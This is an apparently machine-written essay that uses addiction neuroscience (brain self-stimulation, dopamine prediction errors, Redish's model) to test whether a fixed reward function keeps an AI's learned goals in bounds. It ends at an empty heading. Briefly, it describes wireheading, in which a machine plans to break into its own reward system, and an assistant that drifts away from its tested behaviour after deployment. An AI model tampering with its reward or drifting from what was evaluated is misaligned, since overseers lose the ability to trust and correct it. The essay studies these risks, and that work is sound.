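# Addiction as a test of whether a fixed reward system keeps learned goals in bounds

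## The claim that a fixed reward system keeps learned goals in bounds

Addiction is a condition in which a person keeps seeking or taking a drug, or keeps up an activity such as gambling, despite serious harm. Researchers dispute how far the behaviour is involuntary. Neuroscientists have long studied addiction as a disturbance of the reward system, through which brains learn what to pursue and what to avoid. It also interests people who work on AI safety, because many machines learn from rewards too, and their designers want to know whether a fixed reward system will keep a machine's learned goals close to what they intended.

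Take a man who has used cocaine for some years and wants to stop. He has lost a job over it and deleted his dealer's number. He tells his sister he is finished and means it, but two weeks later he is asking around for a new dealer.

This man was born with much the same rewards as his sister, and nobody has changed them since. Eating is good when he is hungry, pain is bad, and so on through a list that does not include cocaine. He learned to want cocaine, just as he learned everything else he knows about it. He thinks his goals have ended up far from what his inborn rewards favour, even though one might expect a brain that learns its goals from a fixed set of rewards to keep them close.

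### A part that steers and a part that learns

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a model of the brain that makes this expectation easy to state. He published it in 2022 in an online series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he has since revised. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn and do most of what people can.) The third part, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain by whether a region learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. Byrnes puts more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume in the Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds what the genome specifies directly, such as how to vomit,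 when to get goosebumps, and which events count as rewards.

On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's cortex are similar learning machines that end up doing different things largely because different rewards train them. The squirrel gets something like a reward for burying nuts in autumn, and the human gets one for rising in other people's esteem. Byrnes admits the example is oversimplified.

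The Steering Subsystem has its own crude senses. It can respond to a sweet taste or a looming dark shape, but it has no representation of debt, popularity or soy sauce. The Learning Subsystem builds those concepts over a lifetime, in locations that the genome cannot specify in advance. A goal such as getting out of debt therefore cannot be an inborn reward and must develop from inborn rewards and learning together. The same is true of the goal of getting cocaine and, less obviously, the goal of giving it up.

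The two-part picture is still a hypothesis, and Byrnes does not claim to have originated it. A broadly sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details. The essay cites supporting evidence, such as a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues. The survey found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would look for many specific inborn instructions. The essay also describes the steering part as "relatively static", with some capacity for rewiring, so "fixed" is an approximation even in the model that uses the idea most.

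Discussing drugs requires separating several meanings of "reward". The reward function is the rule that determines which events count as good or bad, and by how much. Byrnes calls its components innate drives. The reward signal is the message that reaches the learning system when an event triggers the reward function, or when something imitates that message. The learning machinery is whatever changes in response. A fixed reward function can give different outputs because the body's state is one of its inputs. Food produces more reward on an empty stomach, for example, without any change to the rule.

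Cocaine acts mostly downstream of the reward function. It blocks the proteins that clear dopamine, a chemical messenger central to learning from reward, out of the gaps between neurons. Dopamine then builds up in the striatum, much as it might after very good news. The man's learning system therefore received a reward signal, even though his reward function may never have classed cocaine as food, warmth, company or anything else worth having.

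### How a value comes to match a reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward, supplies a simple rule for what happens next. The learner keeps a stored estimate V, the learned value, of how much reward a situation leads to. After each step it corrects the estimate:

V ← V + αδ, where δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received. V(next) is the value of the situation the learner has moved into, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts it for being in the future. V(now) is what the learner had expected. The difference δ is the prediction error, positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when worse. The learning rate α sets how much of the error goes into the correction.

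Suppose pressing a lever always brings a pellet worth a reward of 1, and the episode then ends, so V(next) is 0. Let α be 0.1, and suppose the animal starts with no expectation of reward.

| Press | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.387 | 0.651 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.995 |

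Each press closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the value after n presses is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The error never quite reaches zero, but by the fiftieth press it is so small that learning has effectively stopped. If the pellets then stop, the error turns negative and the value drops to about 0.9, then about 0.81, and so on.

Earlier cues also gain value from the rewards they lead to. Suppose a light precedes the lever. The light brings no reward itself, but it leads to a situation worth nearly 1, so with γ at 0.9 its value rises towards 0.9. Once the animal has learned this, the pellet causes no prediction error. The error occurs instead when the light comes on unexpectedly, because the light predicts a reward. A street corner where someone used to buy drugs could come to attract them in the same way.

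Brains seem to learn by a similar rule. The essay in Asterisk recounts that the firing of some dopamine neurons closely parallels the prediction error in the equation, and Byrnes assumes a rule of this family in his own model. When a value is too high, the reward falls short of the prediction and the rule lowers the value. This self-correction is the best reason to think that fixed rewards might hold learned goals in place. But the rule corrects V towards whatever r is received, and it has no term for where r came from.

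### Why the claim matters for machines that keep learning

For most of the history of chatbots the question hardly arose, because released models did not learn from their users. Developers trained a model, froze its parameters, tested it and released it, so people used the same model that had been tested. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), Fazl Barez imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then keeps learning from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have honest reasons. Because the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it picks up this pattern and refuses less often. After six months the test report no longer describes the model in use, even though nobody attacked it.

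Byrnes made the point more bluntly in 2023, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. If a machine learns continuously, as brains do, then any experiments on it are open to question as soon as it learns something new. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) compares this to the way people change on the job. Someone whose firm rewards billable hours may become less honest about how they spent their time.

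How much of this already exists depends on what counts as learning. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that adapt within one conversation, systems that store memories between conversations, and systems that change their own parameters. It reports that the first two are widely used, while parameter changes after release are still a research topic. Copies of the same system already diverge as they interact with different users.

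What a machine has learned may change as it keeps learning, so an evaluator who cannot certify its goals directly might look instead at the parts that could stay fixed, its reward function and learning rule. If these were enough to keep the machine's goals in bounds, the evaluator could certify them once and let the machine keep learning.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) propose something similar in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, but they don't rely on reward alone. They ask designers to guarantee how the learning algorithm behaves rather than any particular thing it learns. The user defines a measure of harm, and the algorithm must keep the harm of whatever it returns within a limit, with a probability the user also chooses. In one test, on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, their algorithm never proposed a treatment that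 made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials, while a standard algorithm often did, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

That result shows that one can sometimes vouch for a learner without inspecting each thing it learns. But the standard algorithm's reward function included a sensible penalty, and the penalty was not enough. A requirement of statistical confidence made the difference. For example, the version of the algorithm that predicts numbers sets aside part of its data, checks its candidate answer against that part, and returns nothing if the answer fails. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework does not cover harms the user never thought of.

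In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes testing each design by running agents built to it through many simulated worlds and seeing what sort of adults they become, before letting any of them into the real world. He is optimistic about the biological precedent. He argues that evolution had to get brains that learn for themselves to serve reproduction, and that it approximately succeeded, since people whose goals lead them away from having children are uncommon and selection works against them. Byrnes is much more pessimistic about machines, but agrees that inborn drives have a large influence. He credits them with most of the kindness that children grow up to show, and finds crediting parents for it almost as odd as thanking them for a child's four-chambered heart.

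This evidence supports the claim, but it comes from conditions similar to those in which the drives evolved. Natural selection has had no time to adapt the drives to purified cocaine, which dates from the nineteenth century.

A different worry is that knowing the reward function and the learning rule may not be enough to predict how the learner will develop. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting, where the equations are well understood but small measurement errors still ruin long-range forecasts. This alone does not refute the claim, which is about limits. A forecaster who cannot predict whether it will rain in Oxford on a given day next spring can still rule out a temperature of sixty degrees Celsius. A more serious problem for the claim, which they also raise, is that a learning system may have several stable states, each of which draws in a system that comes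 close and keeps it there. A hundred test runs that all settle into a harmless state are then little evidence about the others. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest favouring update rules that bring learners with different histories back together. That property would be a reason for confidence in the learning rule, but a rule can be fixed without having it.

### The premises and how each can fail

Put as an argument, the claim needs three premises.

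1. The reward function favours what it is meant to favour in every situation that the learner will meet.
2. Learned values track the reward that actually arrives.
3. Neither the reward system nor the learning system changes.

If all of these premises hold, the learner pursues what it has learned to value, it values what brings reward, and what brings reward is what the reward function is meant to favour. The last premise ensures that this stays true over time, and it is the only premise about the reward system being fixed. Someone who argues that the goals must be all right because the inborn rewards have stayed the same has checked only that premise and assumed the others.

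When the first premise fails, the result is misdirected reward, in which the reward signal fires for something it was not meant to favour. Crude senses make this likely, because a circuit that treats certain tastes as a sign of energy-rich food will respond to those tastes in a factory product as readily as in a fig. Misdirected reward also includes signals that bypass the reward function, as cocaine's does, because the two look alike to the learner. A detailed reward function is hard to check against every situation, and nobody has a full description of the human one. Byrnes notes in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that he and Cannell disagree even about how complicated it is.

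Value mismatch, the failure of the second premise, occurs when what the learner has learned no longer matches the reward that would actually arrive. The lever example makes this look less likely than it is, because the animal meets the same situation fifty times. Byrnes collects harder cases in *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth part of his series. A history of rewards is always compatible with more than one lesson, so a child whose parents punish lies may learn not to lie, or not to get caught. The learner may also credit the wrong cause, as when someone punched by one twin flinches at the other. And a learner that can think of new plans has to judge them by their resemblance to old ones, so its estimates are least reliable for its most original plans. In drug users, the pull of a drug may also grow while the pleasure does not, though how far wanting and liking separate is contested.

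The third premise fails because the pursuit itself, or the drug, changes the reward system or the learning system. This is not unusual, since a drug acts chemically on the brain, which does the learning. An evaluator's first-day approval of the reward function and learning rule would no longer apply some months later, because they would have changed.

The same person may show all of these failures. Cocaine triggers a reward signal that nothing in the person's life warrants, the value he learns to place on the drug may outlast the reward, and repeated use may change the circuits involved. It is still useful to sort drugs, gambling machines and rich food by which premise fails, because the remedies differ. Improving the reward function doesn't help a learner that learns the wrong values from it, and learning perfectly from a false signal makes matters worse.

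AI researchers have names for part of this scheme. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes defines outer alignment as agreement between what the designer intends and what the reward function rewards. Inner alignment is agreement between the reward function and the learned values, so that the learner's estimate of a plan matches the reward the plan would bring. In a machine, misdirected reward is a failure of outer alignment, and value mismatch is a failure of inner alignment. Altered machinery fits less neatly into these categories. Byrnes discusses a machine that manipulates its own learning under inner alignment, but a change to the reward function would also disrupt outer alignment.

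The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" come from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In that paper, an outer search, comparable to evolution, produces a whole mind with its own goals, and inner alignment means that those goals match the aim of the search. In Byrnes's usage, the genome corresponds to the code that a programmer writes, and the learning happens within one lifetime. Inborn drives that fail to serve reproduction are therefore an inner failure in the 2019 sense but an outer failure in Byrnes's.

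Byrnes also argues that the second premise can lead to wireheading, which means obtaining the reward signal directly instead of through the events it was meant to mark. If a machine's values track reward perfectly, even for plans it has never tried, it will correctly rate highly a plan to break into its own reward system and turn the signal up, and it will carry the plan out. If its values don't reflect the reward that plan would bring, the machine is safe from it only because the second premise is false. To avoid this problem, "every situation" in the first premise must include those in which the learner can get at its own reward signal, which is a demanding requirement for a reward function. Byrnes instead gives up the requirement that the machine's values track reward accurately. He thinks an update should be prevented if it makes the machine better at predicting reward but also more inclined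 to tamper with it.

### Unwanted by whose standard

Saying what a reward is "meant" to favour requires a standard, and at least three are in use. The biological standard is what a drive did for the survival and reproduction of the ancestors who had it. Another is what the person would endorse after calm and informed thought. A third, for machines, is what the designer intended.

The standards can disagree. In a thought experiment by Scott Alexander, which Byrnes quotes, aliens land and prove that they created us. They explain that they meant us to eat our children but left out the gene by mistake, and they offer to install it. Parental love is a fault by the standard of the designers' intention, but it works well by the standard of evolutionary function. Parents who thought the matter over would fight to keep it, even though they understood what the aliens had intended. Evolutionary function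 and considered wishes can also conflict, as they do in people who are happily childless.

The most important standard for judging the man who keeps looking for cocaine is his own considered wish to stop. This standard is awkward for the claim about fixed rewards because, on Byrnes's account, every human desire comes directly or indirectly from the reward function, so the wish to stop has the same ultimate source as the search for a dealer. Byrnes treats such conflicts as a gap between what someone wants and what they want to want, and he suspects that in people they almost always involve pride or shame in the eyes of others. That seems too narrow here, because the man could wish he did not want the drug simply because he foresees losing another job. He keeps looking for cocaine even though he has learned, through the same reward function, to dread the consequences.

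## Brain stimulation and cocaine as reward signals that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine affects several chemical messengers at once, so a cocaine user's behaviour is poor evidence about what a false reward signal does by itself. A cleaner test would give an animal the signal without any drug, food or other benefit. Researchers have done something close to this since the 1950s, first with electrodes and more recently with light.

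### Rats that pressed for current

The psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept going back to the spot where it had received current, as Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds and Milner (1954) then reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats would repeatedly press a lever whose only effect was to send a brief current to certain parts of their brains.

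Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, compared how often rats pressed a pedal with and without brain stimulation. The pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, so a rat was bound to step on it now and then. Without current, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With current to the rear of the hypothalamus, they often pressed it 5,000 times an hour. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so the rat had to let go and press again to get more. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate when it woke.

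To test whether pressing the pedal was just a compulsion brought on by sitting next to it in a small box, Olds made hungry rats run a maze for the current. They learned it almost as fast as other rats learned it for food, and the time for their first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four. They had not yet received any current that day, so they must have been heading for something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for the current than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did for food.

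In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to stay alive. The schedule was harsh, since rats that could eat at any time would not have faced this choice. Still, these hungry rats passed up available food for a current that did nothing for their bodies.

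These rats could have kept pressing even if they had learned to expect the current. A hungry rat also keeps pressing for pellets that it fully expects, because their learned value is high. But eating each pellet makes the next one worth less, and stimulation through a hypothalamic electrode seems to have no such effect. Olds did find this decline at some other sites. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, further forward in the brain, pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access all day.

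The current's effects were also partly connected to ordinary drives. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that rats would work for stimulation at every site in this region where it made them eat, and that going without food often made them work much harder. Some electrodes may therefore have excited part of an inborn feeding drive, while others imitated the signal such a drive sends.

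### A few human patients

The human evidence is thin, and some of it comes from experiments that would be indefensible today. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in psychiatric and neurological patients and let a few of them stimulate themselves. One young man, whose homosexuality Heath was trying to change with the same electrodes, pressed as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when staff disconnected him. Another patient, who had narcolepsy, said that one button made him feel he was building up to an orgasm. He said he pressed it frantically to try to reach the orgasm, but he never did.

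In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a different kind of case, a 48-year-old woman whose surgeons had put an electrode into her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to keep it from her, then soon demanded it back. She wanted to be rid of the stimulator but kept seeking it, much as the man who has deleted his dealer's number wants to quit but keeps seeking the drug.

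Nobody knows how typical these people were. Heath's patients were few and seriously ill, they had reasons to please their doctor, and he had no comparison group. Portenoy's patient was one woman, whose doctors published her case because it was unusual. It is also unclear which neurons the electrodes excited in any of these patients, or how much pleasure the patients felt. Some researchers interpret self-stimulation as wanting without much pleasure. The patient who never reached his orgasm fits that interpretation better than the young man, who reportedly felt euphoric.

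### Standing in for a prediction error

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip. Blocking dopamine disrupts self-stimulation, which suggested that dopamine mattered, but as *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) points out, the early methods could not target particular cells or pathways. With optogenetics, researchers can target dopamine neurons. They use a virus to put a gene for a light-sensitive protein into those neurons only, then run an optic fibre to them. A pulse of light makes the neurons fire without stimulating neighbouring cells.

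By then neuroscientists had good reason to think that dopamine carried the prediction error. In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared the learning rule with recordings from monkeys. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) says that 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected one failed to arrive, and no differently when a fully expected one came. But this was a correlation, and *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) explains that nobody could test whether the firing caused learning until researchers could use light to trigger it at a chosen moment.

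Steinberg and colleagues did so in 2013, using blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone means sugar water is coming. The experimenter now plays the tone and turns on a light at the same time, and the sugar water arrives as before. The rat learns little or nothing about the light. The tone already predicts the sugar water, so the error is zero and the rule adds nothing to the light's value.

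The experimenters followed this procedure, but on the trials that combined tone and light, they made the rats' dopamine neurons fire as the sugar arrived. When the light later came on alone, these rats went looking for sugar more than control rats did. The artificial burst had apparently supplied an error that the sugar no longer caused. In another experiment, the sugar stopped being as good as expected, and rats that received a burst when it was due were slower to stop looking for it. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) reports that monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine stimulation to one followed by the same juice alone, within 20 to 25 repetitions.

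Some researchers dispute that such bursts add value to a cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which rats received dopamine bursts while learning which event follows which. The cues gained no value, but the rats learned to connect each cue with whatever came next, even when that was another cue without value. If this is right, the learning rule in this report leaves out part of what dopamine does. The result doesn't cast doubt on the many earlier experiments showing that animals will work for stimulation.

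### The mice that kept pressing and the mice that stopped

Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested whether stimulating dopamine neurons alone could produce something like compulsion. Their mice pressed a lever that turned on a light in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons. All the mice learned to do this, and within days they were taking the daily maximum of 80 stimulations in under an hour. An injection of cocaine made them press much less, which suggests that the drug and the light act on the same circuit.

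After twelve days of training and three baseline sessions, Pascoli and colleagues paired every third stimulation with a half-second foot shock, signaled by a new cue. They chose a shock that would stop a well-fed mouse from pressing for sugar. They classed a mouse as persisting if its intake fell by less than 20 percent and as giving up if its intake fell by more than 80 percent. Other mice went through the same schedule with cocaine or sugar as the reward.

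| Reward | Mice | Persisted | Gave up | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 (29%) | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 (73%) | 1 |
| Sugar | 13 | 0 | 11 (85%) | 2 |

Hardly any mice fell between the two groups. The split has held up across studies, though the shares vary. In a larger experiment by the same group, 60 percent of the mice persisted and 40 percent quickly stopped, according to the University of Geneva press release *Drugs of abuse* (2018). Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020), in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, put the share that persist at about half for stimulation and about a fifth for cocaine. For cocaine, *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (2022) reports that 8 mice persisted and 27 gave up. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* describes the same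 division of mice under a similar protocol.

The persisting mice did not seem to want the stimulation more than the others did. Before the shocks began, Pascoli and colleagues kept raising the number of presses required for one stimulation until each mouse quit, and both groups quit at about the same number. Nor did the persisting mice feel less pain, at least when the experimenters dipped their tails in hot water. But the groups did come to differ during training. Mice that would later persist seemed impatient, making more and more useless presses in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and getting it.

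Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps to weigh options, fired more readily in mice that persisted than in those that gave up. The shocks alone did not explain this, because mice that received the same shocks without controlling them did not show the change. Pascoli and colleagues then used a drug to quieten these neurons in 16 mice, and only 5 persisted. When they tested the same mice again without the drug, 14 persisted. Some of that rise could come from practice, because all the mice had the drug in the first round, but 5 in 16 is also well below the 23 in 34 that persisted in the original group.

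In the 2018 experiment, the connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a region involved in selecting actions, was stronger in mice that persisted. NCCR-Synapsy, the Swiss research network that supported the work, reports that increasing the circuit's activity made a mouse that had stopped pressing start again compulsively, while reducing it made a compulsive mouse stop. The mice were genetically identical, so genes cannot fully explain why some persisted. The cause might be small differences in experience or chance events as the circuit develops.

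These experiments have limits as models of addiction. A mouse gets its shock the moment it presses, whereas a person may lose a job months after starting to use a drug. Engeln and Ahmed (2024), in *The multiple faces of footshock punishment in animal research on addiction*, accept that shock tests have been useful but warn of weaknesses in the method. Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) raised the question of how well light mimics drugs, whose effects on the brain are more complex. A smaller share of mice persisted for cocaine, which is a reason to take that question seriously, though Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation may simply be more addictive than any drug.

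The split also matters for the claim about fixed rewards, because two mice with the same genes could receive the same false signal the same number of times, work equally hard for it, and still respond differently once pressing began to hurt. The false signal was enough to make every mouse press, but whether a mouse stopped depended on something downstream of the signal.

### Redish's model of a surge that expectation cannot offset

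In 2004, before any of the optogenetic work, the neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed a mathematical account of why the self-correction that limits other learned values might fail for a drug. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* starts from the ordinary case, in which the prediction error for a food pellet shrinks to zero as the animal comes to expect it.

Cocaine raises dopamine by a chemical route that doesn't depend on what the animal expected. If dopamine carries the error, Redish reasoned, then cocaine produces a positive error every time, however well the animal predicts the drug. He calls this surge D and writes the error as

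δ = max(γ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D)

where R is the ordinary reward that the drug also brings and "max" takes the larger of the two quantities separated by the comma. As long as the drug is better than expected, the larger quantity is the ordinary error plus the surge. Once the learned value has overtaken the ordinary reward, the ordinary error turns negative and would begin to eat into the surge. At that point the larger quantity is D alone. The error never falls below D, so the value never stops rising.

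The table compares a pellet and a drug, each with an ordinary reward of 1. As in the earlier lever example, α is 0.1 and V(next) is 0 because nothing follows the reward. D is 0.5, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Use | Error, pellet | Value after, pellet | Error, drug | Value after, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.651 | 0.581 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 2.979 |
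| 100 | 0.00003 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 5.479 |

For about the first ten uses, the drug and the pellet look much alike, and someone who saw only this stage might mistake the drug for a more rewarding pellet. From the twelfth use on, the drug's value rises by exactly 0.05 (α times D) with each use, passing 5 at the ninety-first. The pellet's value stays at 1 however many pellets the animal eats.

The value keeps growing only because the model's formula prevents expectation from cancelling the surge, not because the surge is large. If D were just extra reward, with no max in the formula, the value would level off at 1.5, and the animal would have a strong but stable liking for a strong reward.

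In Redish's model the animal picks each option in proportion to its value. Given a choice between the drug and an alternative worth 1, it would choose the drug about half the time after ten uses and about 85 percent of the time after a hundred. Even then, it would choose an alternative worth 5 nearly half the time, so the model does not predict that addicts always take the drug. Redish thinks this may be why rewarding drug users with vouchers for abstaining helps, and why it doesn't always work. He also expects vouchers to help most early, before the drug's value has grown too much.

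In his simulations, consumption of the drug fell about half as steeply as consumption of a natural reward when the cost of both rose, because the drug's value kept growing too. Those simulations used a much smaller surge, 0.025 compared with an ordinary reward of 1. With a surge that small, early use depends almost entirely on the ordinary reward, and the surge becomes the main influence over hundreds of choices. This shift doesn't require the animal to become more sensitive to dopamine.

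The model also implies that an experienced animal's dopamine should rise twice, first at the cue that comes before the drug and again when the drug arrives. With natural rewards, the second rise disappears once the animal has learned to expect the reward. Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which rats that had learned to link a cue with cocaine showed both rises. That fits the model, but cocaine raises dopamine chemically, so the second rise is not surprising. It is harder to tell whether the rats keep learning from it.

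The model looks least like addiction when pressing stops delivering the drug. R and D are then both zero, so the error is large and negative. A value of 5.479 falls by a tenth with each unrewarded press and is below 1 after seventeen. Mice behave a little like this. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, found that mice quickly cut down their pressing when it no longer brought stimulation. Redish concedes that simple decay is a poor model of how such learning fades, partly because it cannot explain how readily the behaviour returns.

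An animal that stays away from the lever, unlike one that presses it without result, has no errors to learn from, so its stored value doesn't change. Pascoli and colleagues took mice out of the box for 30 days, and the mice pressed hard when they were put back, even though the lever now produced only the cue and not the stimulation. Someone who comes home after a month in a clinic may be in a similar position, because going without the drug gives them no experience of taking it without effect.

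### Does cocaine defeat blocking?

Redish offered a test that could prove him wrong. If cocaine always produces a positive error, it should prevent blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue because another cue already predicts the reward. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts cocaine should still learn about a light added later, because the drug causes a dopamine surge on every trial. In the worked example, an error of 0.5 would remain to drive learning about the light.

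The experiment by Steinberg and colleagues does not confirm this, although dopamine stimulation did prevent blocking in it. Their rats first received the stimulation when the light was added, so it was unexpected. Even an ordinary extra reward that learning could eventually cancel would have taught the rats something about the light at that stage. A proper test has to use the drug from the start of training, before the light is added.

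Panlilio and colleagues tested for blocking in 2007. Their rats learned that one cue went with cocaine, and the experimenters then added a second cue. When later tested alone, the second cue sustained much less responding than it did in rats that had not first learned about the original cue. Blocking therefore still occurred with cocaine, contrary to the model's most straightforward prediction.

The result is hard to reconcile with an error that never falls below D. It suggests that rats learn to expect cocaine and, once they expect it, stop learning from it, much as they do with food. In a 2014 study of nicotine, however, Jaffe and colleagues found blocking in rats that responded less for the drug but not in those that responded most. A surge that learning cannot cancel might therefore occur with some drugs or in some animals. Alternatively, whatever makes an animal a heavy user might disrupt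 blocking in some other way.

Dezfouli and colleagues had already tried to repair the model in 2009. They kept the surge but added a baseline that the brain subtracts from every reward, and assumed that long drug use raises it. Put simply, if the baseline rises to 0.5 in the worked example, it cancels a surge of 0.5. The drug's value stops growing and a second cue gains nothing, so blocking returns. But the baseline also reduces every other reward, so the animal now learns a value of only 0.5 for a pellet that used to be worth 1. This repair explains Panlilio's result only if the drug has changed the reward system, which is a larger claim than Redish needed to make.

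Redish thought values were highly unlikely to grow without limit, because the brain tends to compensate for drugs' effects. He tried a version in which each use made dopamine 1 percent less effective. In the worked example, the surges would then add no more than 5 to the drug's value, however long the use continued. But the error would stay positive for hundreds of uses, so a second cue would still gain some value.

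Other objections concern the role of dopamine. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, points out that mice without dopamine still develop a preference for cocaine, and that rats given larger doses wait longer between them instead of responding faster. The finding in mice is a real difficulty for any model that relies on dopamine alone. So is a finding cited by Lüscher and colleagues, that animals keep taking heroin after losing most of their dopamine. The finding in rats seems less damaging, since an animal can value a drug highly and still have had enough for the moment, and Redish acknowledges that his model leaves out how animals regulate their drug levels. Animals may even regulate stimulation in a similar way. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice did not tire of stimulation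 as they tire of food, but they adjusted their pressing when the number of presses required changed, as if to keep the amount of stimulation steady.

Redish later moved to a broader account. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) propose that addiction can arise from faults at several points in how a brain makes decisions. Other researchers have built models with a separate level for habits. The 2004 model is still the clearest statement of how a false signal could make a sound learning rule fail, but for cocaine the evidence from blocking experiments is against its central assumption.

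### A simulated addict

AI researchers have also used the model. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) trained a program to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. They added a "drug" to the usual seeds. In one version, the drug was worth 1.5 times as much reward as a seed but lengthened the snake by four squares instead of one. In another, it was worth six times as much and added eight squares. Eating the drug gave a larger immediate reward but made the rest of the game harder.

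Programs trained with a rewarding drug scored worse than programs for which the drug was worthless. They also ate slightly more drug than seed, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these programs had settled into a mediocre strategy and that more exploration might have led them to a better one.

They drew on Redish's work but did not include his surge. Their drug was a larger immediate reward, which a learner can come to expect like any other. They also derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour, but their experiments did not meet it. On their board of 64 squares, with a snake that starts at length four, meeting it would require a drug worth more than 55 times as much as a seed. The study is an early attempt to apply ideas about addiction to machines, but it shows little about what a program would do with an error it could not cancel.

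### Which premise fails

The first premise of the argument for fixed rewards fails in all these animals, because each receives a reward signal for something, such as stepping on a pedal, that its inborn rewards do not exist to encourage. When a hypothalamic electrode excites part of a feeding drive, the reward rule is unchanged, but its input falsely indicates that something good has happened. When light makes dopamine neurons fire, the signal bypasses the rule.

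Neither brain stimulation nor cocaine needs to alter the reward function. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats were starving beside the food lever, but as far as anyone knows, food would have been as rewarding as ever if they had eaten it.

If Redish were right, the second premise would fail too. The learned value of 5.479 is more than the drug delivers, which would be 1.5 even if the surge counted as reward. The learning rule would still be working correctly, adding up the errors it receives just as it does for food. But the drug would distort the error itself, which the rule needs in order to correct a value that has grown too high. The blocking result suggests that this does not usually happen with cocaine, at least in rats.

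The third premise is harder to settle. In the mice that persisted, the connection between the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum had changed. This altered their machinery for learning and choosing, but it is not a change in which events count as good or bad. The raised baseline that Dezfouli and colleagues propose would come much closer to such a change, because it would reduce how much can be learned from every ordinary reward. They introduced it partly to repair a model, and blocking alone cannot show that the raised baseline exists.

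## Wanting a drug more without liking it more

In Redish's model, a drug's learned value grows too high. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, published an older theory in 1993, called incentive sensitization. It holds that the learned value can stay correct while the person wants the drug more and more. If the theory is right, the man who deleted his dealer's number could be looking for a new dealer without expecting to enjoy the cocaine much.

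At the time, most theorists thought that people first take drugs for pleasure and later keep taking them to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, list facts that this view explains poorly. Nicotine is addictive but not strongly pleasurable. Cocaine is addictive even though withdrawal from it is often mild. Many people also relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended.

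### Three findings

The theory combines three findings.

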